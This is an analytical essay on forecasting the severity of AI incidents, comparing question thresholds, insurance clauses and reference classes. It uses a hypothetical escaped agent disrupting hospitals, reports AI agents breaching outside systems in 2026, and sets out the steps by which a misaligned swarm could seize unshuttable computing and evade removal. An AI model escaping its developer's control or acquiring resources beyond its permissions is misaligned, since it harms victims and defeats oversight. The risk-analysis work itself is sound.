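The chance that the next AI agent breach will be large depends partly on where one breach ends and the next begins. OpenAI's agents reached outside systems in May 2026 and again in July, which could count as one 54-day incident or two shorter ones. People who write forecasting questions and insurance contracts have to choose a rule in advance, and that rule can cap how much of a continuing incident's harm counts. If only three days of harm count, a year-long incident scores no higher than a three-day incident that does harm at the same rate.

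Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer and disrupts the computers of a different hospital group each day for 40 days, until responders contain it. Each group loses $60 million, and two of its patients die because treatment comes too late. In total, the incident causes $2.4 billion in losses and 80 deaths.

### The same 40 days under six rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The report's wording does not limit how long the event can last.

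The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini set a much tighter rule by asking how many thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, an AI system will cause within a three-day period by 2027. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces his question on a site where people bet play money on predictions.

Another Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, covers a single event, not cumulative damage from several incidents, and values each death at $10 million. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. A second Metaculus question has the same wording but requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

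The widest definition of one event covers all the harm from one type of risk, such as fraud or cyberattacks, over five years. It comes from a survey of 272 experts described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The table applies each rule to the hospital incident, ignoring inflation. The third column divides the money threshold by the number of deaths treated as equally serious.

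| Threshold | Harm that counts together | Value of one death | Result for the 40-day incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | One event of any length | $2 billion | Yes, on day 25 |
| None (Carlini asks for a size) | Three days of harm | $1 million | $180 million |
| $1 billion, including deaths | One event | $10 million | Yes, on day 13, if it is one event |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | One event | $10 million | Yes, on day 17 |
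| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | One event | $200 million | No |
| More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion | All harm from one type of risk over five years | $100,000 | No, but it adds to the total |

Under the $1 billion rule, the answer changes if the person judging the question treats each hospital group as a separate incident. Each incident would then involve $80 million of harm, including deaths, which is far below the threshold. The examples on Manifold suggest a looser reading. One is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, which counts as a single event even though it would take at least 100 conversations, perhaps over years.

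Carlini's rule limits the time window but doesn't require the deaths to share a cause. If self-driving cars become common, all the deaths they are at fault for count towards the total. Fifty unrelated fatal crashes a day would therefore count as 150 deaths over three days, while the hospital agent would count as six.

Deadlines can also exclude part of an incident's harm. If the hospital agent escaped on December 20, 2027, it would have caused $960 million of harm, including deaths, by the end of the year. A question about a $1 billion incident by the end of 2027 would resolve as "no", even though the harm would continue for another 28 days.

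The largest value in the third column is 20,000 times the smallest. Under the rule that requires 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, the crash of one full airliner would count, but a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not. Even NotPetya's losses were far below $100 billion.

### Forecasts of a large AI event

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62 percent chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and a one in two chance that it happens by 2035.

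Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This list mixes finite accidents with continuing incidents. The institute's summary groups the expected causes but doesn't include any past cases that respondents used for comparison, so the 62 percent could come mostly from crashes or mostly from failures that last for weeks. The figure is better evidence of how often AI will pass a fairly low threshold than of how much harm one event will do.

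Forecasters on Metaculus seemed far more worried than the experts. In 2025, 135 of them gave a 75 percent chance of an event with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Multiplying the experts' 62 percent by their one-in-four chance gives about 16 percent by 2031, even though the experts' threshold for deaths is lower.

Some of the gap may come from events that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill few people. WannaCry and NotPetya were in that range. But the groups may also disagree about the risk itself. The surveys ran at different times, and multiplying two medians only roughly estimates what a typical respondent believes. Traders on Manifold were closer to the Metaculus forecasters. In July 2025, the traders put the chance of a $1 billion incident at 45 percent by the end of 2027 and 71 percent by the end of 2030.

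### Harm from one risk over five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the results of the three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, which ran in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The participants came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

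For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a loss such as the collapse of democratic norms. If governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remain above 10 percent and all 24 remain above 5 percent.

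Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a figure of 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and described a catastrophic outcome as "an event". But according to the wording that MIT FutureTech published, the experts were asked how likely each level of harm was to result from a risk over five years, rather than from a single event. Forty-two incidents like the one at the hospitals would together exceed $100 billion, although none would be catastrophic alone.

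For some risks, the total could pass the threshold without any large incident. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses over five years would be about $105 billion. Only losses caused by AI would count, but those could all come from small frauds.

The length of the window matters for deaths too. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster, defined as events that kill more than a million people in a year. A disease that killed 900,000 people a year for five years would not meet that definition, but its 4.5 million deaths would easily pass the five-year threshold.

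The Delphi results are also averages, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine experts gave a risk a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth gave it 85 percent, the average would be about 10 percent and the median 2 percent. So the 21.5 percent for one risk and the 16 percent for any large AI event don't necessarily contradict each other, and neither is a forecast of how severe one incident will be.

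### Sizes beyond the threshold

A yes-or-no question can resolve while an incident is still going on, in which case the answer doesn't reflect any later harm. Losses from the hospital agent pass $1 billion on day 17, so the question resolves as "yes" whether responders contain the agent on day 18 or day 400.

Two thresholds give more information than one. At one point in 2025, 36 people gave a forecast of 25 percent on the Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The forecast was 40 percent that October, when Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) listed the question as related.

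If events happen independently at a constant average rate and the chance of at least one is *p*, the expected number is −ln(1 − *p*). A 75 percent chance then means 1.39 expected events above the lower threshold, and a 25 percent chance means 0.29 above the higher one. About 21 percent of the events above the lower threshold would therefore also pass the higher one. Dividing 25 by 75 gives a third instead, because it ignores the chance of several smaller events. Using the October forecast, the share would be 37 percent.

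This is only a partial estimate of severity, because it doesn't show how much larger those events would be. The higher threshold is ten times the lower one in deaths and 200 times in dollars. If 21 percent of events are at least ten times as large, a power law has an α of about 0.68, compared with about 0.30 if they are at least 200 times as large. Both values are below 1, where the cap largely determines the average, and neither question suggests a cap.

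Questions that ask about size directly leave a similar gap, because their largest range has no upper limit. In December 2025, traders on the Manifold version of Carlini's question put a 64 percent chance on the smallest range of harm, below 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5 percent on the largest, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The site displayed an expected value of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, which would require outcomes in the largest range to average about 2.8 million deaths or $2.8 trillion within three days. If they averaged 500,000 deaths or $500 billion instead, the expected value would fall to about 28,000 deaths or $28 billion.

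The market apparently had only three traders, so its odds mean little. But any average calculated from ranges depends heavily on what is assumed about the top range if that range has no upper limit and a substantial probability. A forecaster should publish the probability of each range and state separately what they assumed about the top one to calculate the average.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Almost every disaster in recorded history, including COVID-19, had a death toll between the 50 in the other question and the 800 million in this one.

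The respondents disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would get that large. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings that lead governments to require protections first. Their argument is partly about containment, and forecasts for disasters of intermediate size would help show how much weight people give it. A respondent who expects early warnings to work should give a much lower chance to a million deaths than to a thousand.

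### Few results to score

The Metaculus question about cyberattacks was whether a major one would use a language model in some important way before 2025. The 132 forecasters ended up giving this almost no chance, and the question resolved as "no". That result doesn't show how much damage such an attack would do.

Forecasts of rare, severe events take far longer to test than forecasts of common ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent yearly chance to an AI incident that costs more than $100 billion, and another gives 0.1 percent. Each year without such an incident slightly favours the second forecaster, by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99. After about 330 such years, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. If two forecasters gave yearly chances of 60 and 40 percent to a common event, the evidence would reach that ratio after eight years without one.

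A single severe incident would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late for the forecast to help anyone prepare. The usual scoring method, the Brier score, also gives forecasters little reason to care about the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the true chance is 1 percent, forecasting 0.1 percent instead worsens the expected score by only 0.00008.

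Results can also depend on who assigns the blame. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* relies on official findings or credible reports of them by major news organizations. This rule makes the question easier to settle, but deaths that nobody traces to an AI system won't count, and official findings may arrive years after the harm. Traders put the chance of a yes at 73 percent in February 2026.

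Forecasters can get more practice by predicting whether incidents will exceed $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, since losses of these sizes happen often enough to score the forecasts. Good results would show skill at judging ordinary incidents, but wouldn't show that the same forecaster could judge the rare, most severe ones.

### How insurers limit open-ended losses

Insurers can't wait centuries to learn whether their tail forecasts were right, so they write limits into their contracts. The simplest is a policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI policies have limits of up to $50 million. If the developer of the hospital agent had a policy with a $50 million limit, its insurer would pay at most about 2 percent of the $2.4 billion loss, however long the incident lasted.

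Exclusions remove some causes of harm from coverage. Since January 2026, standard contract wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding losses that begin with a fault in an underlying AI model, because three companies supply more than 80 percent of the business market and one fault could therefore lead to thousands of claims at once. They concede that applying this exclusion requires good technical records, since it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused a loss.

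Insurers also must decide which losses belong together. An aggregation clause combines related losses into one, so that a single limit applies to all of them. Courts have struggled to apply these clauses. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

When deciding whether several losses are one event, courts usually consider whether they were close together in time and place. Trout and colleagues argue that these tests work poorly for digital harm. For example, the same agent might cause losses at forty hospital groups in different cities, weeks apart. A contract could instead name the common cause that makes several losses one event, such as a particular agent or a faulty set of training data.

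Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, often put an hours clause in contracts for storms and floods. The clause groups all losses within a set number of hours into one event. Suppose one insurer covers all the hospital groups in full and has a reinsurance contract with a 72-hour clause. The 40 days of losses would count as 14 events, thirteen of $180 million and one of $60 million.

| Reinsurance terms | Payout if the 40 days are one event | Payout if they are 14 events |
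|---|---|---|
| Pays the first $100 million of each event | $100 million | $1.36 billion |
| Pays everything above $200 million in each event | $2.2 billion | Nothing |

A time limit on each event may not limit the total payout, because another event can start when the first one ends. Splitting the incident into separate events raises the payout more than thirteenfold under the first contract, but under the second it leaves the hospitals' insurer to pay the whole loss.

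Some contracts pay when a measured quantity passes a set level, so nobody has to value the losses first. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, for example, used measures including an outbreak's size, growth and spread. But the measure may not match the harm. A contract that paid when a worm infected a million machines would have paid for Conficker but not for the far more damaging NotPetya.

Catastrophe bonds can use triggers like these. Investors put money into a trust and receive interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. The amount in the trust caps the payout. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance coverage, partly because setting aside the full amount is expensive.

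Some researchers hope that the prices of AI catastrophe bonds would reveal what investors think about extreme risks. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI companies know far more about the risks than investors do and somebody would still have to pay for a careful assessment. Even if investors were well informed, the price would mainly reflect the chance of losing the money in the trust, rather than how much harm could follow once that money was gone.

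### Larger losses and the capital to cover them

Trout and colleagues think AI incidents are becoming less frequent per use but potentially more severe. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

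Trout and colleagues cite a series of cases as evidence for more severe losses. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Lawsuits over deaths followed, and they expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions. They also point to AI models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

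The lawsuits are weak evidence of a thicker tail. If the number of incidents doubles every year, the largest loss will tend to rise even if each incident is no more likely to be severe. Several of the amounts are also claims or guesses about settlements. The new hacking abilities are a better reason for concern, because they could change what a single incident can do. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if the industry makes little effort to control them.

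Heavy tails matter to insurers, who must hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $19 million is enough in more than 99 percent of years. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1 percent yearly chance of a fault that causes them all to claim at once. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it needs $1 billion to cover the claims if the fault occurs.

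If investors want a return of 5 percent a year on the extra $981 million, that return adds about $49 million to the yearly cost of insurance that pays out $10 million on average. Trout and colleagues warn that this can make premiums unaffordable. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies makes the problem worse, because each policy adds more exposure to a catastrophe than its premium can cover. Even a correct estimate of the average loss is therefore not enough to price the insurance.

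### The insured loss and the total harm

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays but does not stop the harm. In the hospital incident, the losses above the limit fall on the developer, the hospitals and their patients, or on a government that steps in.

Victims may also be unable to claim for much of the harm. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from lost economic activity as frightened people changed their behaviour. Insurers made this worse by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and halted building projects because lenders required the insurance.

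Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars in lost output. Their scenario draws on studies of cyberattacks and the experience of 2001, and assumes that businesses and investors would lose confidence in AI. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance. Still, the distinction between direct damage and lost output is sound, and forecasters should specify which one they are estimating.

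Private insurers are expected to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For nuclear accidents in the US, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Each needs a different severity forecast for the same accident. Private insurers only need to forecast losses up to $500 million, whereas the government needs to know how far losses could exceed $13.5 billion.

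Forecasters who use insurance claims as a reference class should check the policy limits. If two of ten claims were paid at exactly $50 million, the limit on those policies, the two losses were at least that large and may have been much larger. Averaging the ten payments would therefore understate the severity of the class. A loss that a policy excluded may not appear in the claims at all, even if it was the largest of the year.

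## Combining reference classes: damage from a swarm of AI agents

Insurance contracts and forecasting questions can limit which harm from an incident they count, but those limits don't help someone forecasting the total damage a swarm of AI agents could do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that this damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The known losses from that year's breaches were tiny by comparison. A forecaster who gives weight to both his suggestion and those losses has to combine several reference classes in one forecast.

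### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) could have caused a catastrophe.

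He worried about a swarm "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked machines under remote control. He thought this could become possible within 6 to 12 months because AI is improving so quickly. He put the potential damage at "hundreds of billions of dollars", and expected that figure to keep rising if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

Amodei described what a swarm could do but gave no probability that one would do it. The warning will be hard to score, because he could still have been right about the capability even if no such botnet has appeared by September 2027.

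He also didn't explain how he got from the botnet to the damage. For a rough check, we can use two worms from 2017: NotPetya, which cost about $15,000 per infected machine, and WannaCry, which cost about $9,000. At those rates, infecting 20 to 35 million machines would cause $300 billion of damage. Conficker infected about 10 million machines, and about 400 million were vulnerable to WannaCry. So damage on that scale wouldn't require taking over anything close to the entire internet.

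However, losses probably grow more slowly than infections. Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit on losses from a worm released today at about $150 billion, half of what this calculation assumes. They left out worms that change their own code, which might do more damage.

### The objections from security professionals

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected reactions to the warning. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any disaster they like if they don't have to show their assumptions or explain how it would happen. This criticism is fair, because the essay gives no number of machines, duration or loss per machine, but it isn't evidence that the losses would be small.

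Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. She thought it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. The variety of networks and technologies is a strong reason to doubt a complete takeover, but it does little to weaken the damage estimate, because a single flaw in common software can expose hundreds of millions of machines.

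Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute made the objection that matters most for containment. AI agents need a model and the computing power to run it, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost. If AI agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can cut them off, and if they use an open-source model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

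The need for computing power may constrain agents less than he suggests. OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and still needed ten days after an alert to stop every copy. Agents that steal credentials might also run on someone else's account until the owner notices the bill. Only the agents that plan the attack need a model, and the machines they hijack can run ordinary code, so the cost of computing limits the number of agents more than the number of victims.

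Other professionals were closer to Amodei's view. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do "many billions" of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. NotPetya spread in much the same way, through a Ukrainian accounting program, and cost about $10 billion, so Madduluri's estimate is easier to support from past cases than Amodei's.

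According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, many industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack. That is mainly a claim about frequency, so it adds little to a severity forecast unless the insiders say how large an event they expect.

### Past cases on each side

Amodei's forecast requires an incident that spreads quickly, lasts a long time and does serious damage to each machine. No worm in the GovAI study had all three properties. WannaCry was fast but short-lived, Conficker lasted for years but did little harm, and NotPetya spread only within networks.

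Combining the worst features of several cases can produce a total that no real incident could reach, as the Taylor Energy oil leak showed. Conficker may have lasted so long partly because it gave people little reason to make an all-out effort against it. A botnet that cost billions of dollars a day would get far more attention. Still, an adaptive swarm might survive an all-out effort, just as COVID-19 kept spreading while most of the world was trying to stop it.

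The sceptics' best evidence is that known losses from the 2026 breaches were small, but the agents involved ran on computers that their developers or contractors could switch off.

Some events belong in neither reference class. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 percent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks, but that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators and the companies pointed instead to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Anyone who added the outages to a list of AI attacks that week would have been counting ordinary technical failures.

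### Choosing and weighting the classes

A forecaster could choose the classes in this order:

1. Describe how the harm would accumulate and who could stop it.
2. List possible reference classes before looking up their losses.
3. Compare each class with the new incident on growth, detection, means of containment and cap.
4. Include cases that were still running when someone compiled the data, and treat their sizes as minimums.
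5. Give each class a weight equal to the chance that the new incident will turn out like the cases in it.
6. Vary the weights and see how much the forecast changes.
7. Update the weights as the incident runs.

The weighting comes mainly from Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He weights classes equally unless there is a reason not to, gives less weight to classes that largely repeat each other, and invites readers to try different weights. He treats reference classes as a starting point and suggests adjusting the odds with other arguments. Including unfinished cases is standard practice in survival analysis.

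The advice to describe the harm first and to list the classes before looking up their losses doesn't come from a source, and neither do the four points of comparison. They are attempts to avoid mistakes made in earlier forecasts. A forecaster who already knows that breaches cost little and pandemics kill millions can get almost any answer by choosing between them. Listing the classes first also makes it harder to leave out a relevant case, as the US offshore drilling regulator did with Ixtoc I.

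For an AI swarm, the comparison might look like this:

| Possible class | How harm grows | How people notice | What can contain it | What caps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates, such as CrowdStrike's | Nearly all at once, then with time until repair | Computers stop working | The supplier withdraws the update and users repair their machines | The supplier's customers |
| AI agent breaches of 2026 | With the number of agents and how long they run | Monitoring, or a later search of the records | The developer or the victim cuts off access | Agents available and their computing budgets |
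| WannaCry and NotPetya | Very fast copying | Encrypted or wiped files | A kill switch, patches or disconnection | Vulnerable machines within reach |
| Epidemics | Repeated doubling | Illness, sometimes after patients have infected others | Isolation, distancing and vaccines | People who can still be infected |
| Oil blowouts | Fairly steady flow | Usually obvious at once | A capping stack or relief well | Oil and pressure in the reservoir |

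Oil blowouts resemble a spreading swarm poorly, so the forecast shouldn't use their losses, but they show how to estimate duration from the steps needed to stop the harm. Epidemics resemble a swarm in their growth and in the problem of late detection, but their death tolls can't sensibly be converted into the cost of a cyberattack. WannaCry and NotPetya are closer matches, although they aren't fully independent cases.

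A swarm that depends on its developer's computers belongs mostly with the 2026 breaches. If it can pay for or steal its own computing power, the forecaster should shift weight towards worms and incidents that nobody contains for a long time.

### A mixture of three classes

Suppose a forecaster uses three classes: finite failures, such as outages and breaches that end quickly; worms, which spread widely before people contain them; and long-uncontained events, which keep doing serious damage for weeks or months. The weights and averages below are invented, but the worm figure lies between the usual estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, and the largest figure matches Amodei's warning.

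| Class | Weight | Average loss | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite failures | 70% | $50 million | $35 million |
| Worms | 25% | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Long-uncontained events | 5% | $300 billion | $15 billion |
| All classes | 100% | | $16.3 billion |

Long-uncontained events have a 1 in 20 chance but account for 92 percent of the average cost. The most likely kind of incident is a finite failure, which costs about $50 million on average. So "probably tens of millions" and "$16 billion on average" could both describe the same forecast.

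Some of the assumptions matter far more than others:

| Change | Overall average |
|---|---|
| None | $16.3 billion |
| Finite failures cost twice as much | $16.3 billion |
| Worms cost twice as much | $17.5 billion |
| Long-uncontained events cost half as much | $8.8 billion |
| Four percentage points move from long-uncontained events to finite failures | $4.3 billion |

Lowering the chance of a long-uncontained event from 5 percent to 1 percent cuts the average damage by almost three-quarters, yet few people could explain why they chose one figure over the other. Finite failures remain the most likely class by far at either figure, so the change is easy to miss in a forecast that describes only the most likely outcome. More research on ordinary breaches would barely affect the average unless it also showed how often such breaches escape control.

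The chance of exceeding a stated loss can be more stable, depending on the threshold. Suppose 1 percent of finite failures, half of worms and all long-uncontained events cost more than $1 billion. The overall chance is then 18 percent with the original weights and 14 percent after the four-point change. Suppose also that no finite failures, 1 percent of worms and 60 percent of long-uncontained events cost more than $100 billion. The same change lowers the chance of exceeding that threshold from 3.3 percent to 0.9 percent. Either set of weights would therefore be adequate for a hospital planning for a billion-dollar incident, but not for a government planning for a much larger one.

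An incident's duration can quickly change the weights. Suppose new harm is still occurring after a week in 1 percent of finite failures, 20 percent of worms and 95 percent of long-uncontained events. To update the forecast, multiply each class's weight by its chance of lasting that long, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

- Finite failures: 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which becomes 7 percent.
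- Worms: 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050, which becomes 48 percent.
- Long-uncontained events: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which becomes 45 percent.

The average rises from $16 billion to about $139 billion, even if the average loss in each class stays the same. If the forecaster had given a long-uncontained event a 1 percent chance at the start, that chance would now be 14 percent and the average $46 billion. A starting chance of zero would stay at zero however long the swarm kept running. So it makes sense to keep some weight on a class that seems unlikely, and perhaps some on an outcome that doesn't fit any class on the list.

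### Weighing reference classes for AGI

Freitas-Groff faced similar problems when he looked for past cases that might resemble superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people across a wide range of abilities. He estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. These estimates don't measure the size of the harm from a single incident, so they can't serve as inputs to a severity forecast.

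He considered the arrival of more intelligent species, known extinction risks, governments and corporations, earlier technologies, existing AI systems and defective products. He gave the most weight to the species class, because many arguments about AGI already draw on comparisons between humans and other animals, and the second most to known extinction risks. He found some of the classes unhelpful but included them because he expected other readers to value them.

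Choosing the members of a class sometimes mattered as much as weighting it. About half of the species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other primates that had caused such extinctions. He therefore also divided the figure by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. The same extinctions thus gave figures of about 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent, depending on whether the class was humans, great apes or all primates.

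He then calculated two kinds of average within each class. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies the n estimates and takes the nth root, which averages their orders of magnitude. He applied the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. The table shows some of his weighted averages over 50 years.

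| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 15 |
| Serious product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | 36 |
| Extinction from earlier threatening technologies | 3.94% | 2.78% | 1.4 |

The known extinction risks include bioterrorism, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 90,000, and a disruption of the planets' orbits, with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 trillion. The largest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while extremely small ones pull a geometric mean down. For example, the arithmetic mean of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest estimate. Across all the classes, his average chance of extinction was about 4 percent using the arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent using the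 geometric mean.

A geometric mean is the wrong way to calculate the expected loss from the swarm, because the classes describe different possible outcomes. A 5 percent chance of losing $300 billion adds $15 billion to the expected loss, however small the other losses are. A weighted geometric mean of the class averages would be only about $244 million, which would badly mislead a government deciding how much damage to prepare for. A geometric mean can make sense when several people are estimating the same quantity and one of them may be wildly wrong.

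Some of the estimates are also unreliable. For existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff reports a geometric mean of 0.139 percent and a maximum of 0.104 percent. An average can't exceed the largest estimate, so at least one of those figures is wrong. He had very few fatal AI incidents, probably fewer than ten, and called the fit between his curve and the data tenuous. Anyone extending a curve from small AI breaches to a $300 billion loss would face the same difficulty.

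### Whether AI catastrophe has a usable reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. They accept that no event has a perfect one and that the difference is one of degree, depending on how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. A coin toss resembles earlier tosses almost exactly. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. They think extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution can't show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

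They think a probability needs more justification when governments use it to restrict what people can do. For example, a government that limits the release of open AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast. They don't object to academic work on such forecasts, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

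Narayanan and Kapoor quote a reply from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He argues that even events that look unique belong to broader classes. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They answer that such events are still far less unusual than extinction from AI.

Freitas-Groff had earlier answered a related objection called reference class tennis, in which each side keeps proposing the classes that favour it. He replied that some classes would still be more plausible than others, that the range of results could be informative, and that comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. The last reply is the strongest for the swarm. To expect an average loss of $16 billion, a forecaster has to give real weight to an event that lasts far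 longer than WannaCry and does far more damage than Conficker. The calculation doesn't show that this weight is correct, but critics can use it to identify which assumption to dispute.

Their argument is also weaker for large cyberattacks than for extinction, because there are records of worms, stolen credentials and the time people take to install patches. If 73 independent incidents ended without a long-uncontained event, the evidence would favour a 1 percent chance of such an event over a 5 percent chance by 20 to 1. Observing that many incidents might take years, but 73 is far fewer than 100 million forecasts.

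Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger case about the long-uncontained class itself. No known cyber incident has cost $300 billion, so the class that supplies 92 percent of the average has no relevant past case. A forecaster can use past cases to defend the weights and losses for finite failures and, with less confidence, for worms. The 5 percent weight on the long-uncontained class needs a separate argument, and a government that relied on that weight should say so.

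### Building the forecast from causes

A causal model is one way to make that argument. Instead of asking how often similar events have happened, the forecaster lists what would have to happen for the swarm to remain uncontained and estimates the chance of each step. For example, with invented probabilities:

- The swarm can break into widely used software (40 percent).
- It obtains computing power that no developer can shut off (30 percent).
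- It adapts well enough to survive a month of attempts to remove it (40 percent).
- Its goals lead it to do serious damage (50 percent).

Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, which would add about $7 billion to the average loss at $300 billion per event. The result would be about 12 percent if each probability were 1.5 times as large, and about 0.5 percent if each were a third smaller, so the causal model is hardly more precise than a guess at the total. Its advantage is that people with different knowledge can check each part. A cloud company may know how quickly it closes stolen accounts without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

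The probabilities also have to allow for shared causes. Suppose half of all swarms are strong, with chances of 60, 50 and 70 percent at the first three steps, and half are weak, with chances of 20, 10 and 10 percent. The averages are the same as in the list. But a strong swarm has a 10.5 percent chance of completing all four steps and a weak one 0.1 percent, so the average is 5.3 percent, more than double the earlier result. The forecaster can avoid this error by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

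A model like this can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, a swarm might do enormous damage through one software supplier within two days, without surviving for a month. A forecaster who models only one route may therefore underestimate the total risk, much as planners do in the planning fallacy.

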